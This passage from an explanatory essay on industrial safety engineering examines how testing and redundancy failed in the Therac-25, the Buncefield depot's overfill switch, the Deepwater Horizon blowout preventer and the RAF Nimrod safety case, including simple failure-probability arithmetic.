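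AECL could still have justified some trust in a software interlock, but it would have needed a written specification, tests of each part of the program, and end-to-end tests that tried to turn on the beam in every unsafe combination, including while the operator made rapid corrections. Outside reviewers would have needed the source code. The interlock would also have had to run separately from the program it checked, preferably with its own sensor, or one error could have defeated both.

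AECL had little of this evidence. One programmer had written the software over several years, and the company mostly tested it as part of the complete system. AECL told the FDA that no single test plan existed. When users asked about independent review in 1987, the company's representative claimed two outside experts had examined the software, but he could not name them and refused to release the source code.

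*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to the 1993 article, describes a consultant's later inspection of the most critical functions. He found no improper behaviour in the code that controlled beam spreading and energy selection, but the code was too complex for him to express high confidence in it. AECL responded by adding interlocks independent of the computer. The new analysis also assumed one software failure per 10,000 hours. If the 1983 figure of 4 in a billion was also an hourly rate, the new estimate was 25,000 times as high.

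Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that engineers cannot meaningfully assign probabilities to software flaws. She recommends the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. That record cannot show how much the ban on probabilities contributed. The polymer plant's analysts could base an estimate on valve tests, but AECL had no comparable record for its software.

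### What AECL changed

As its first remedy after the Tyler accidents, AECL wrote to clinics telling them to disable the key that moved the cursor up by removing its cap and taping over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or explain the danger, and demanded a new notice and a full plan of correction. The plan was still under discussion when the second Yakima overdose occurred. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

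The final plan, in July 1987, included:

- a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse;
- an interlock to ensure that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays;
- a device that showed operators the turntable's exact position;
- a block on the beam whenever the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions;
- clearer error messages, and a full reset after any interruption related to the dose.

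AECL also corrected the known programming errors and made more than twenty other changes to the software. But the FDA found that AECL's test results for the Tyler correction appeared to show that the correction did not work. AECL's quality assurance manager investigated and reported that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. He said that he and others had seen the machine operate properly, and AECL agreed to repeat the test. Miller later wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe.

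## The high-level switch at the Buncefield oil depot, 2005

Hardware is usually easier to test than software, but a test can miss a fault or even cause one. Both problems affected a switch on a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. On 11 December 2005 the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. People could hear the blast 200 km away. Two British regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency, investigated together as the Competent Authority. Their report, *Buncefield* (2011), explains how both of the tank's protections against overfilling failed.

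### How the tank overflowed

Tank 912 could hold six million litres. A gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and set off alarms as the tank filled. If the petrol rose past the alarm levels, a separate device, the independent high-level switch, was supposed to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

A delivery began at about 6.50 on Saturday evening. Shortly after three in the morning the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the tank as about 96% full while about 550 cubic metres of petrol an hour flowed in. According to Steel (2009), the judge in the damages case *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*, the petrol passed the "high" and "high-high" alarm levels at about 3.29 and 3.34. Neither alarm sounded, because both depended on the stuck gauge. At that rate the petrol must have reached the high-level switch at about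 four o'clock, but the switch did not respond. Steel put the start of the overflow at 5.20 and the Competent Authority put it at 5.37, so a working switch would have closed the valves more than an hour before the tank overflowed.

The falling petrol broke into droplets and evaporated. A white cloud about 360 metres across spread beyond the depot in the still air. A tanker driver reported the smell at 5.50, and a supervisor then diverted the wrong pipeline because he misunderstood which one was filling the tank. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firefighting water pumps, and a spark from a pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. The toll could have been far worse on a working day, since businesses on the neighbouring industrial estate employed about 16,500 people.

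### A gauge that kept sticking

The gauge had a small weight that rested on the petrol, and a motor raised or lowered the weight on a wire as the level changed. After maintenance in August 2005, the gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by winding the weight to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained the gauges. Its engineers adjusted stiff gears and noted that some bearings needed replacing, but nobody replaced them or found the underlying cause.

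Supervisors at Buncefield repeatedly noticed the gauge sticking, although Rasmussen had warned that faults in a well-protected plant tend to go unnoticed. They could clear the fault so quickly that they had little reason to report it. They did not record any of the 14 times the gauge stuck in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed.

The supervisors had few other ways to notice a rising level. The control room's one screen for the gauges could fully display only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. The supervisors also had no direct reading of the flow from the pipeline filling the tank. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button meant to close the valves at the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, Motherwell never tested it, and several supervisors did not know that it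 did nothing.

### The lever and the padlock

The high-level switch was mounted on the tank roof, and a weight hung from it inside the tank, above a lid that floated on the petrol. If the lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet in the switch moved up to a pair of electrical contacts and triggered the alarm and shutdown.

The original switch, from the early 1980s, had no means of testing. The site later added a cord for pulling the magnet up by hand, but by March 2003 the cord on Tank 912 had broken and staff could not test the switch. In July 2004 the depot got a new switch, made by TAV Engineering, with a built-in test lever. The lever had three positions:

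- **Up:** the magnet rose to the contacts, as it would if the tank were too full. Staff used this position for tests.
- **Horizontal:** the magnet could move freely when the lid lifted the weight. This was the working position.
- **Down:** the magnet could not reach the contacts, so the switch could not respond to a high level.

TAV included the test lever's down position for customers who wanted to detect a low level, but it had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without one, the lever could drop and disable the switch. The old switch wasn't necessarily safer, because with its cord broken it could have failed at any time without anyone finding out.

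On TAV's first testable switch, introduced in 1987, a small plate rested in a slot when nobody was using it, and the padlock was only an extra precaution. In 1996 TAV replaced the plate with a larger lever, which was easier to reach and simpler to make, and removed the slot, so only the padlock held the lever in place. TAV's instructions told users to relock the padlock but still described it as a security feature. TAV had checked that the new design kept the functions of the old one but had not systematically analysed how the new design could fail.

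### How the warning got lost

TAV knew that customers used its switches at hazardous sites, but it did not ask Motherwell what this one was for. The HSE, quoted in the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' news report *Guilty list at Buncefield trial grows longer*, said that TAV had visited the depot only once.

Motherwell ordered a switch with a type of contact that TAV intended for jobs such as starting pumps. On the version meant for alarms, lowering the lever would normally have set off the alarm, so staff would have noticed if the lever fell. HSE later warned that some switches with the simpler contacts could fail in the same way, so ordering the correct version might not have prevented the failure.

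Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, and they left it off. The depot belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage, a joint venture between Total and Chevron, but Total's employees ran it. They treated the new switch as a like-for-like replacement, although its checking mechanism looked different from the old one. The depot's safety report called for a formal review when critical equipment changed, but nobody carried one out or revised the test procedure to mention the padlock.

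So after tests, the lever was either down or free to fall. At the last service before the explosion, in November 2005, the engineers again did not fit a padlock.

The test could not reveal the problem because it began by moving the lever. If a tester found the lever hanging down, he would raise it, hear the alarm and record a pass. As HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) explains, an unlocked switch can be inoperative in normal use and still appear to work during a test. A better test would have left the lever in its everyday position and lifted the weight inside the tank. Anyone who knew what the padlock was for could also have checked whether it was there.

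### The arithmetic of hidden failures

Proof tests can still make a layer much more reliable, and a short formula shows by how much. Suppose a switch develops hidden faults at a rate of L per year, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault they find. A fault is about equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The share of time for which the switch is dead is its average probability of failure on demand:

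average probability of failure on demand ≈ L × T / 2.

If, for illustration, L = 0.02, or one fault in 50 years, a switch tested yearly fails on 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1% of demands. If nobody tests it for ten years, the formula gives 10%. The exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT), gives about 9%, because a switch that has already failed cannot fail again. This is an average over the ten years. By the end of the tenth year, the chance that the switch has failed is about 18%.

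These figures assume that each test finds every fault. Suppose instead that yearly tests find only 60% of faults, and the other 40% remain until someone replaces the switch after ten years. The average is then

0.6 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.006 + 0.04 = 4.6%.

Most of this risk comes from faults that the test cannot find, so repeating the test more often would barely reduce it. The lever test at Buncefield, for example, moved the magnet directly, so it could not show whether the floating lid had sunk and would never lift the weight. The depot's schedule called for monthly tests of the alarms but only one test a year of the actual shutdown, started from a single tank. HSE's *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches* warns users that the lever check does not replace more thorough proof testing.

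Faults caused by testing add to the time the switch is disabled. If one test in 20 leaves it disabled until the next test, that adds about 5% to the 1% from random faults. Monthly tests would cut the 1% to less than 0.1%, but the 5% would remain, because staff would have 12 times as many chances to make the mistake and each mistake would last a twelfth as long. Having a second person inspect the switch after every test would help more. If the inspection caught nine mistakes in ten, the 5% would fall to 0.5%.

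A rate of one mistake in 20 is probably far too low for Tank 912. If the lever dropped after every test, the switch was inoperable nearly all the time, even if it passed every test. The Competent Authority found that staff often left the switch inoperable, but no record exists of the lever's daily position, so nobody can calculate the actual probability.

### When a layer may count

The draft standard behind the polymer reactor example became part of IEC 61511, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2003. IEC 61511 covers the instruments that a process plant relies on for safety. Engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide how much protection these instruments must provide. They then have to show that the whole chain, from sensor to valve, can provide it.

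The conditions for counting a layer are much the same as for the polymer reactor. For Tank 912 they would have meant the following:

- **Protection against the particular hazard.** A high-level switch counts against overfilling only if it also closes the valves early enough. An alarm alone needs someone with the time and the means to stop the flow.
- **Independence.** If the initial fault is a stuck gauge, analysts cannot count the gauge's alarms. Nor can they count a supervisor who is watching the same gauge on a screen.
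- **Dependability.** The lowest safety rating in IEC 61511, safety integrity level 1, requires a layer to fail on fewer than one demand in 10. Level 2 requires fewer than one in 100. There was no evidence that the depot's overfill protection met any defined target of this kind.
- **Regular testing.** Staff have to test the sensor, the logic and the valve by a written procedure and keep records. At Buncefield the records were poor, and the procedure did not tell testers to lock the lever in place.

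A stuck gauge disables both the high and high-high alarms, leaving the switch as the only automatic protection against an overflow. Suppose each alarm has a failure probability of 0.1 and the switch 0.01. A stuck gauge will then lead to an overflow once in 100 times. An analyst who wrongly treated the three as independent would multiply their probabilities and get once in 10,000. If the lever is down, the switch is disabled too, and no automatic protection remains.

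Supervisors could have protected the tank without the gauge by working out when the tank would be full. When the delivery began, there was room for 4,971 cubic metres below the high alarm. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the fuel would reach that level in about nine hours, so someone had to switch tanks before four in the morning. But the supervisors had no direct flow reading for this pipeline, and the operators elsewhere who set the flow sometimes changed it without telling them. Writing down the expected finishing time would have helped only if the supervisors had kept checking the rate.

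A handwritten risk assessment at the depot counted the gauge system as level 1 protection, although the gauge was part of the ordinary control system and could cause an overfill by sticking. Other companies made similar mistakes even after the explosion. A task force of regulators and companies proposed that fuel depots use layer of protection analysis to set the reliability of their overfill protection, and gave them until June 2007. UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators, reported that the regulators then reviewed a sample of these assessments and found fundamental errors. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* describes a separate case in which the overfill protection on equipment for capturing petrol vapour depended on the ordinary control system. When the control system failed, the protection failed too and petrol escaped.

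### What the staff believed

The Competent Authority concluded that the switch had given a false sense of security, and the depot's paperwork supports this. Two written instructions stated that "Tank overfill is prevented by a roof mounted Cobham switch", but neither explained how to plan or monitor a delivery. Staff used "Cobham switch" as a general name for such switches. The supervisors had also seen a high-level switch work. In August 2003 the gauge on another tank stuck, the petrol rose about four metres, and the switch closed the inlet valve. An internal report attributed the incident to an inadequate procedure, but Total's head office did not respond.

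It is less clear that trust in the switch made anyone take less care. In 2004 the depot kept using Tank 912 for about three months after people there knew its switch was not working. A busy neighbouring tank ran for at least nine months without one. The records show no special precautions in either case. If trust in the switches had been the main reason for lax monitoring, supervisors would probably have watched these tanks more closely once they knew the switches were not working.

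There is better evidence that staff relied on the gauge's alarms. Supervisors filled tanks far enough to set off a high-level alarm on more than 20% of occasions. Steel concluded that the men on duty that night must have been waiting for those alarms instead of monitoring the level. This looks like false assurance, even though staff knew the gauges stuck. Perhaps they saw a stuck gauge as a nuisance on the screen and did not consider that it would also disable the alarms.

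The misunderstanding about the pipelines may also have played a part. The supervisor in charge apparently believed that a slower pipeline was filling Tank 912. At that rate, the tank would have taken at least 20 more hours to fill, so he might have seen no need to check the level overnight, whatever he thought of the alarms. No supervisor gave evidence at the civil trial, so Steel had to infer much of this from records and what others said.

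In *Buncefield*, an article on the human side of the accident, Macleod (2025) reported that staff had no confidence in the switch. According to Macleod, supervisors set an alarm clock in the control room because they could not trust the gauges and suspected the switches would not stop the flow.

The Competent Authority's account supports only part of Macleod's. It confirms that supervisors used the clock, mainly to track changes of fuel on a pipeline they controlled and sometimes as a reminder that a tank was nearly full. One supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. He may have distrusted the existing switch, or he may have thought such switches useful enough to want another. Macleod mentions 14 call-outs for the gauge, whereas the Competent Authority counted 14 times when it stuck, some of which the supervisors fixed themselves. If Macleod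 is right about the switch, it gave no false assurance to the supervisors who doubted it, but it could still have given false assurance to managers.

The effect of misplaced confidence was clearest on the board of Hertfordshire Oil Storage, which met twice a year and never scrutinised the safety report a contractor had prepared. According to the report, the walls built around the tanks to contain spills complied with industry codes, but their joints were neither leakproof nor fire resistant, and staff had already seen some leak. After the explosion, fuel and firefighting water escaped through the joints and contaminated the groundwater. Auditors had checked that safety systems existed, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked.

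The Competent Authority linked the board's lack of scrutiny and unjustified confidence to its decisions to delay hiring a ninth supervisor and not to pay for further barriers to keep spills on the site. The board went without these protections partly because it believed the depot was safe, although this belief was about the depot as a whole and not the switch in particular.

### Convictions and a cheap repair

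The criminal cases ended in July 2010 with convictions for all five companies charged:

| Company | Role | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the depot where the tank overflowed | £2.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | The joint venture that owned it | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran a neighbouring depot whose spill walls also leaked | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems 2003 | Installed and maintained the switch | £1,000 |
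| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | £1,000 |

The court also ordered the companies to pay £4.08 million in costs. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the total of fines and costs at almost £10 million, but the itemised amounts add up to about £8.4 million. The judge in the criminal case blamed slackness and complacency more than cost-cutting.

The civil claims were much larger, at more than £750 million. In March 2009 Steel held Total liable for the supervisor's negligence and found that its head office had also failed to establish an adequate system for preventing overfills. He did not decide how far the switch's failure contributed to the accident. Chevron had at first argued that it was not a cause, and Steel would not let the company change its position after TAV had settled and left the case.

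HSE had warned other sites in July 2006, during the investigation. Companies in Britain and abroad used the same switches, and many had left off the padlock because they too thought it was only for security. One misunderstanding could therefore have disabled overfill protection at many depots at once. HSE told operators to check immediately that the lever was locked. If they could not confirm that a switch worked, they were to take other precautions, such as measuring the level by hand. TAV later added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below horizontal, even without a padlock.

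## The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Unlike the high-level switch at Buncefield, the emergency system on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had several backups. Any one of four computers on the seabed could send the command to shut the well. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well and exploded on the rig. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later and the well leaked for 87 days. The second volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes hidden faults in both halves of the emergency system. But the Board concluded that the system had probably operated that night and that the well stayed open for another reason.

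### What a blowout preventer does

Drilling crews hold back oil and gas with the weight of drilling mud, a heavy fluid that fills the well. If the pressure in the rock exceeds that of the mud, oil and gas flow in, and unless the crew stops the flow it can become a blowout. A blowout preventer is a stack of hydraulic closing devices at the top of the well. The one at Macondo sat on the seabed about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) down, at the foot of the riser, the wide pipe that connected the well to the rig. It had four kinds of device:

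- **Annular preventers** squeeze a rubber ring around whatever is in the well, or close an empty one.
- **Pipe rams** seal the space around the drill pipe but cannot close an empty well.
- **The blind shear ram** has two blades that cut through the drill pipe and then seal the well. It is the last resort.
- **The casing shear ram** cuts thicker pipe but does not seal.

The preventer normally stands open so that pipe and mud can pass through it. BP, which oversaw the drilling, and Transocean, which owned the rig, each required two barriers against a release. Both accepted an open preventer as one of the two, even though it protects people only if something reliably closes it.

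In ordinary use, the crew provided this link. They had to notice oil and gas entering the well and press a button before the flow became too strong. According to a simulation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the flow began at about 8:51 p.m. By the time the crew closed an annular preventer at about 9:43, oil and gas had passed it on the way to the rig. The preventer's rubber did not seal.

The preventer had an automatic system, called the deadman, for emergencies in which nobody could press the button. It closed the blind shear ram when three things had failed: power and communication from the rig, communication between the preventer's two control pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. A fire or explosion could easily cause all three failures.

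The preventer had two control pods, blue and yellow, which opened the valves feeding its rams. Either pod could do this alone, so a fault in one would not disable the preventer. Each pod contained two computers, each with its own 9-volt battery for emergencies, and a 27-volt battery that both computers used to open the valves.

### Four faults in two pods

In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken or in the wrong place. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical study for the Board, traces how the missing connections drained the deadman's 27-volt battery. The deadman should have saved the battery until power and communication failed, but one computer behaved as though they already had and began using the battery to monitor the hydraulic pressure. The drain started when the preventer went down to the well on 8 February, and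 sometime in the next ten weeks the battery became too weak to open the valves. Both of the pod's computers needed that battery, so this was a common-cause failure.

The battery had also exceeded the maximum age that Cameron, the manufacturer, recommended. But age was probably not the main cause, because the pod's 9-volt batteries, which did more work, still held enough charge when investigators tested them.

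The yellow pod had a different fault, in the valve that sent high-pressure fluid to the blind shear ram. The valve opened when current through a coil of wire created a magnetic field that lifted a plunger. It had two coils, one for each computer, and either could open the valve alone. But someone had wired one coil backwards, so when both computers switched on their coils, the magnetic fields cancelled each other and the valve stayed shut.

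The yellow pod probably worked only because the 9-volt battery in one of its computers had failed. That computer never switched on its coil, so the other coil opened the valve alone.

| | Both computers working | One computer dead |
|---|---|---|
| Both coils wired correctly | Valve opens | Valve opens |
| One coil reversed | Valve stays shut | Valve opens |

A technician who replaced the failing battery and checked nothing else would probably have disabled the yellow pod, and therefore the whole deadman system.

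The U.S. Chemical Safety Board inferred this sequence from tests of the recovered pod and of a similar valve that it miswired in the same way. In the first test of the recovered pod, the ram closed only after a delay, presumably when the weak battery gave out. In later tests it closed at once. These tests took place in air at about 21°C. Batteries deliver less power in the cold, so this one was probably too weak to run its computer on the seabed, where the water was near 2°C.

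### What the crew tested

Transocean and BP regularly inspected the parts of the preventer that the crew needed for daily drilling, and the crew operated them every week. These weekly tests included closing the blind shear ram, but they used its low-pressure hydraulic circuit, which was meant for closing an empty well. The deadman used a high-pressure circuit meant for cutting pipe, which had different electronics and a different valve. The ram could therefore pass every week without revealing the reversed coil.

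Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman before or after the preventer went down to the well. Neither regulations nor industry guidance required such tests, and the crew could not read the charge of the batteries on the seabed. In a 2003 study for the offshore regulator, West Engineering Services had warned that the first sign of a faulty deadman would be its failure in an emergency.

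Even a test of the whole system could have missed the faults, because the crew on the rig could not test each of the four computers individually. Leaving aside the reversed coil, each computer can be working or dead, which makes 16 combinations. The ram closes in 15 of them, but only one has all the backup the designers intended.

If each pod independently fails on 5% of demands, the system fails on one demand in 400. If one pod is already dead, the system has no backup and fails on one in 20, but it would still usually pass a test of the whole system.

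Testing every component separately would not have been enough either. The miswired valve would have opened with either coil powered alone and stayed shut only with both powered. Only a test without the yellow pod could have revealed the blue pod's dead battery. Cameron's factory procedures covered both cases by having technicians power the coils one at a time and then together, and run the deadman sequence from each computer in turn. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that neither miswired pod could have passed.

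Transocean's own instructions for rebuilding these valves included the test with both coils. Internal emails suggest that workers rebuilt the faulty valve on the rig, but the company could find no record of a test. Its records also make it hard to tell which pod an entry refers to, because the rig had three pods for two positions and different logs identified them by number, colour or position.

### Why the ram could not seal the well

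At about 9.47 p.m. the crew closed a pipe ram, which sealed the well. The first explosions came two minutes later and probably cut the lines from the rig to the preventer. A few minutes after that, someone on the bridge pressed a button meant to close the blind shear ram and release the rig from the well, but nothing happened.

In the Board's account, the deadman had probably fired by then and the blind shear ram's blades had moved in. But the drill pipe had bent to one side, and part of it lay beyond the ends of the blades. The blades squashed this part instead of cutting it, so the ram could not close fully. The ram also punctured the pipe, and oil began to flow again from a well that the pipe ram had sealed minutes earlier. If this is right, the last safety layer reversed the effect of an earlier one, though the earlier seal might not have survived the loss of the rig.

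The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that closing the pipe ram had itself bent the pipe. The pressure inside the pipe rose sharply, while the pressure around it, above the ram, was much lower and kept dropping. No pipe is perfectly straight, and on a slight curve the outer wall is a little longer than the inner wall. The pressure inside the pipe therefore acts on a larger area on the outer side and bends the pipe further. With enough pressure, the pipe buckles. Engineers call this effective compression, and they already knew it was a hazard in pipelines and risers.

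The well might therefore have flowed even if the pods had been in perfect order. The Board's news release, *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014), warned that such buckling could cause blowout preventers to fail even at the best-run companies, and that crews were unlikely to detect the buckling.

### Where Det Norske Veritas differs

The American government had already hired an engineering company, Det Norske Veritas, to examine the recovered preventer. The company's *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011) agrees with the Board on the main point, that the blind shear ram failed to seal the well because the pipe had buckled and part of it lay outside the blades.

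The two accounts differ on what bent the pipe. Det Norske Veritas concluded that the flow had pushed the pipe upwards until a thick joint jammed against the closed annular preventer and the pipe below it bowed. The Board calculated that the flow alone could not have supplied enough force.

They also differ on when the ram closed. Det Norske Veritas thought the evidence pointed to the morning of 22 April, about 33 hours after the explosions, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered a separate emergency system. Det Norske Veritas could not rule out that the deadman had closed the ram on the first night.

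Part of this disagreement comes from a mistake with test equipment. The Det Norske Veritas team powered both coils of the yellow pod's valve when it meant to power one, and one when it meant to power both. It therefore recorded that the valve opened with both coils on, as it should, and attributed the valve's odd results to deposits that had built up in storage. A second round of tests revealed the mistake after the company had published its report. Det Norske Veritas also ran those tests, but a court order did not allow it to interpret the results.

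Det Norske Veritas thought the pipe had most likely bent as soon as the well began to flow. If so, the ram would have trapped it whichever system closed the blades and whenever they closed, and the faults in the pods did not decide the outcome. The faults could have mattered if the pipe bent later, under its own weight, once the burning rig no longer held it up, because a prompt cut might then have worked. The Board considered this explanation unlikely but could not exclude it.

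### Three different checks

Testing the preventer could have meant any of three things:

| Check | How to carry it out | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| A part works | Power both coils together; measure each battery under its normal load | The reversed coil and the weak batteries |
| The chain works | Cut off power, communication and hydraulic pressure, with only one computer active at a time | A dead pod hidden by a working one |
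| The chain works in accident conditions | Close a ram of the same design on off-centre pipe under pressure | Blades that cannot cut the pipe |

Drilling companies do not regularly cut pipe with a working preventer, because doing so can damage the ram. One clean cut would also prove little about its reliability. They rely instead on the manufacturer's tests and formulas, which are useful only if they cover the conditions in the well. At Macondo those conditions could differ in at least three respects:

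- **Position.** The ram could cut pipe in the centre of the well but not pipe against the side.
- **Pressure.** A common assumption in the industry was that the annular preventers would be open when the ram closed. If one had sealed at Macondo, the pressure would probably have been too high for the ram to cut even centred pipe.
- **Thickness.** For most of the drilling the crew used pipe 6⅝ inches across, which the ram could not reliably cut according to formulas that Cameron published in 2007. It had cut such pipe once, in 2003.

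On the night of the accident, the annular preventer leaked and the pipe was a thinner 5½ inches, so only the pipe's position kept the ram from working.

No test can cover every condition, and nobody seems to have expected a pipe ram to bend the pipe. But engineers did not need to foresee that to ask whether the shear ram could cut an off-centre pipe. Det Norske Veritas recommended that the industry study whether shear rams can cut pipe anywhere in the well. Its computer model of an off-centre cut produced deformation much like that in the recovered pipe, so at least some of this work can be done without destroying a ram.

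### Whether trust in the preventer led to more risk

The best evidence that the companies relied on the preventer is how they counted barriers. BP planned to remove the mud from the upper part of the well before setting a cement plug there. After that, the main barriers left until the plug was set were the cement at the bottom and the open preventer. If the companies had not counted the preventer, their own rule would have required another barrier, perhaps the upper plug. This order of work would be a case of false assurance if the planners chose it because they trusted the preventer, but the Board's account does not establish that they did. The crew had a more immediate reason to go ahead, because people on the rig had misread a pressure test and believed that the cement had sealed the well.

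Transocean's 2003 risk assessment counted the preventer's redundant controls as a safeguard. The assessment was approved with a statement that adequate controls were in place and the risks were tolerable. The statement documents a belief that the rig was safe, but it was written seven years before the blowout and did not concern the well involved.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board inferred from the miswiring that the companies had relied too heavily on redundancy. That is possible, but the companies could have left the system untested without trusting it much, because no rule required a test and the design prevented the crew from testing the four computers separately.

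The companies clearly accepted extra risk with the thicker pipe. Emails show that at least one senior supervisor knew the blind shear ram was not rated to cut it. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram first and then close the blind shear ram on the empty well. The driller could do this by hand, but the automatic deadman system could not perform the sequence. BP's rules called for a documented risk assessment of any such limit, and the Board found none. The supervisor's emails suggest that the crew knew about the weakness and accepted it, though some people may have been falsely assured that the workaround covered every emergency.

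### Testing rules as of June 2014

At the time of the accident, American regulations did not require rigs like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman. The offshore regulator later made it compulsory and required crews to test it on the rig and again once the preventer was on the well. The regulator also required the blind shear ram to be able to cut pipe at the highest pressure expected in the well. These rules were in force when the Board published its report in June 2014 and may have changed since.

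The Board thought they still left a gap, because they did not specify how to test the deadman. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for preventers recommended testing it by cutting off electrical power and hydraulic pressure to the whole preventer. A preventer with only one working computer could pass that test. With fresh batteries in the blue pod, the Deepwater Horizon's preventer could have passed it on deck despite both wiring faults.

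Britain, Norway and Australia also required an independent specialist to confirm that critical equipment was suitable and remained in good condition. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board saw value in this, but warned that without an active regulator it could become a formality in which one company pays another to vouch for its safety. Outside inspectors had examined the Deepwater Horizon in the weeks before the accident. Their recommendations included repainting, treating corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying the annular preventers.

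## The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, 2002–2009

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board worried that independent checks on drilling rigs could become a formality, as one already had in British military aviation. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. About 18 months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough for its work. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes of the accident and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the main dangers and that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

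### How a safety case is built

The author of a safety case has to show three things, according to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*: that they have identified all the risks, that suitable controls are in place, and that someone keeps checking whether the controls work. The document has four main ingredients:

- **Claims** are statements about the system, such as "the train is safe". Authors divide a broad claim into narrower ones that are easier to support.
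- **Evidence** can include test results, analyses and service history. Guidance from the Ministry of Defence also allows expert judgement.
- **Arguments** explain why the evidence supports the claims.
- **The hazard log** lists the ways the system could cause harm, with the risk and the controls for each. An entry stays open until someone has dealt with it.

In a safety case, the claim that a fire in one of an aircraft's bays is very unlikely might rest on the narrower claims that fuel rarely leaks into the bay and that the insulation on a hot pipe there rarely fails. If maintenance records put each fault at one flight in 1,000, the author might multiply the two rates and expect both faults on one flight in a million. That argument could be wrong even if both records are accurate, because a burst pipe might tear off its own insulation and damage the fuel seals beside it. The two faults would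 then often occur together.

A safety case can't stop a leak or put out a fire, so it protects people only if a reader notices an uncontrolled danger and has the aircraft repaired or grounded.

### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a development of the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in October 1969. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, identifies three design flaws that the manufacturers introduced about ten years apart:

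- **About 1969:** Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to restart another in flight. As SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, explains, the duct ran through the bottom of a bay by the No. 7 fuel tank, where leaking fuel could pool. It was also close to fuel pipes with many couplings that could leak.
- **About 1979:** British Aerospace added a further hot-air duct to supply extra air-conditioning equipment.
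- **About 1989:** British Aerospace made equipment for refuelling in the air a permanent fitting. If a tank overfilled, its relief valves could now release fuel during flight.

On its last flight, XV230 refuelled from a tanker. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday call. The burning part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

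The RAF's Board of Inquiry could not visit the crash site because of the fighting. According to *Military Aircraft Accident Summary XV230*, the Board instead used interviews, evidence from the troops who secured the site, the accident data recorder and part of a damaged mission tape. The Board concluded that fuel had escaped, either by overflowing during refuelling or through a leaking coupling, and that the hot duct had ignited it.

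Haddon-Cave agreed about the duct. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow, and next most likely from a leaking coupling. He considered it possible but much less likely that a burst duct had damaged the couplings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reported that most of the wreckage later disappeared, and that BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, said nobody would ever definitively determine the cause. But all three explanations involve fuel meeting a very hot duct in the same bay, so a good safety case could have dealt with the danger without establishing which was most likely.

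### A hazard log full of open entries

In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry unit responsible for supporting the fleet, carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

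Many of the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. By the rule of thumb applied to the Therac-25's hours of use, even 30 years without a fire of this kind would rule out only rates above one every ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in use for only about 15 years by 2004, which raises that limit to one every five years. The aircraft were also getting older, and the RAF was flying them harder over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

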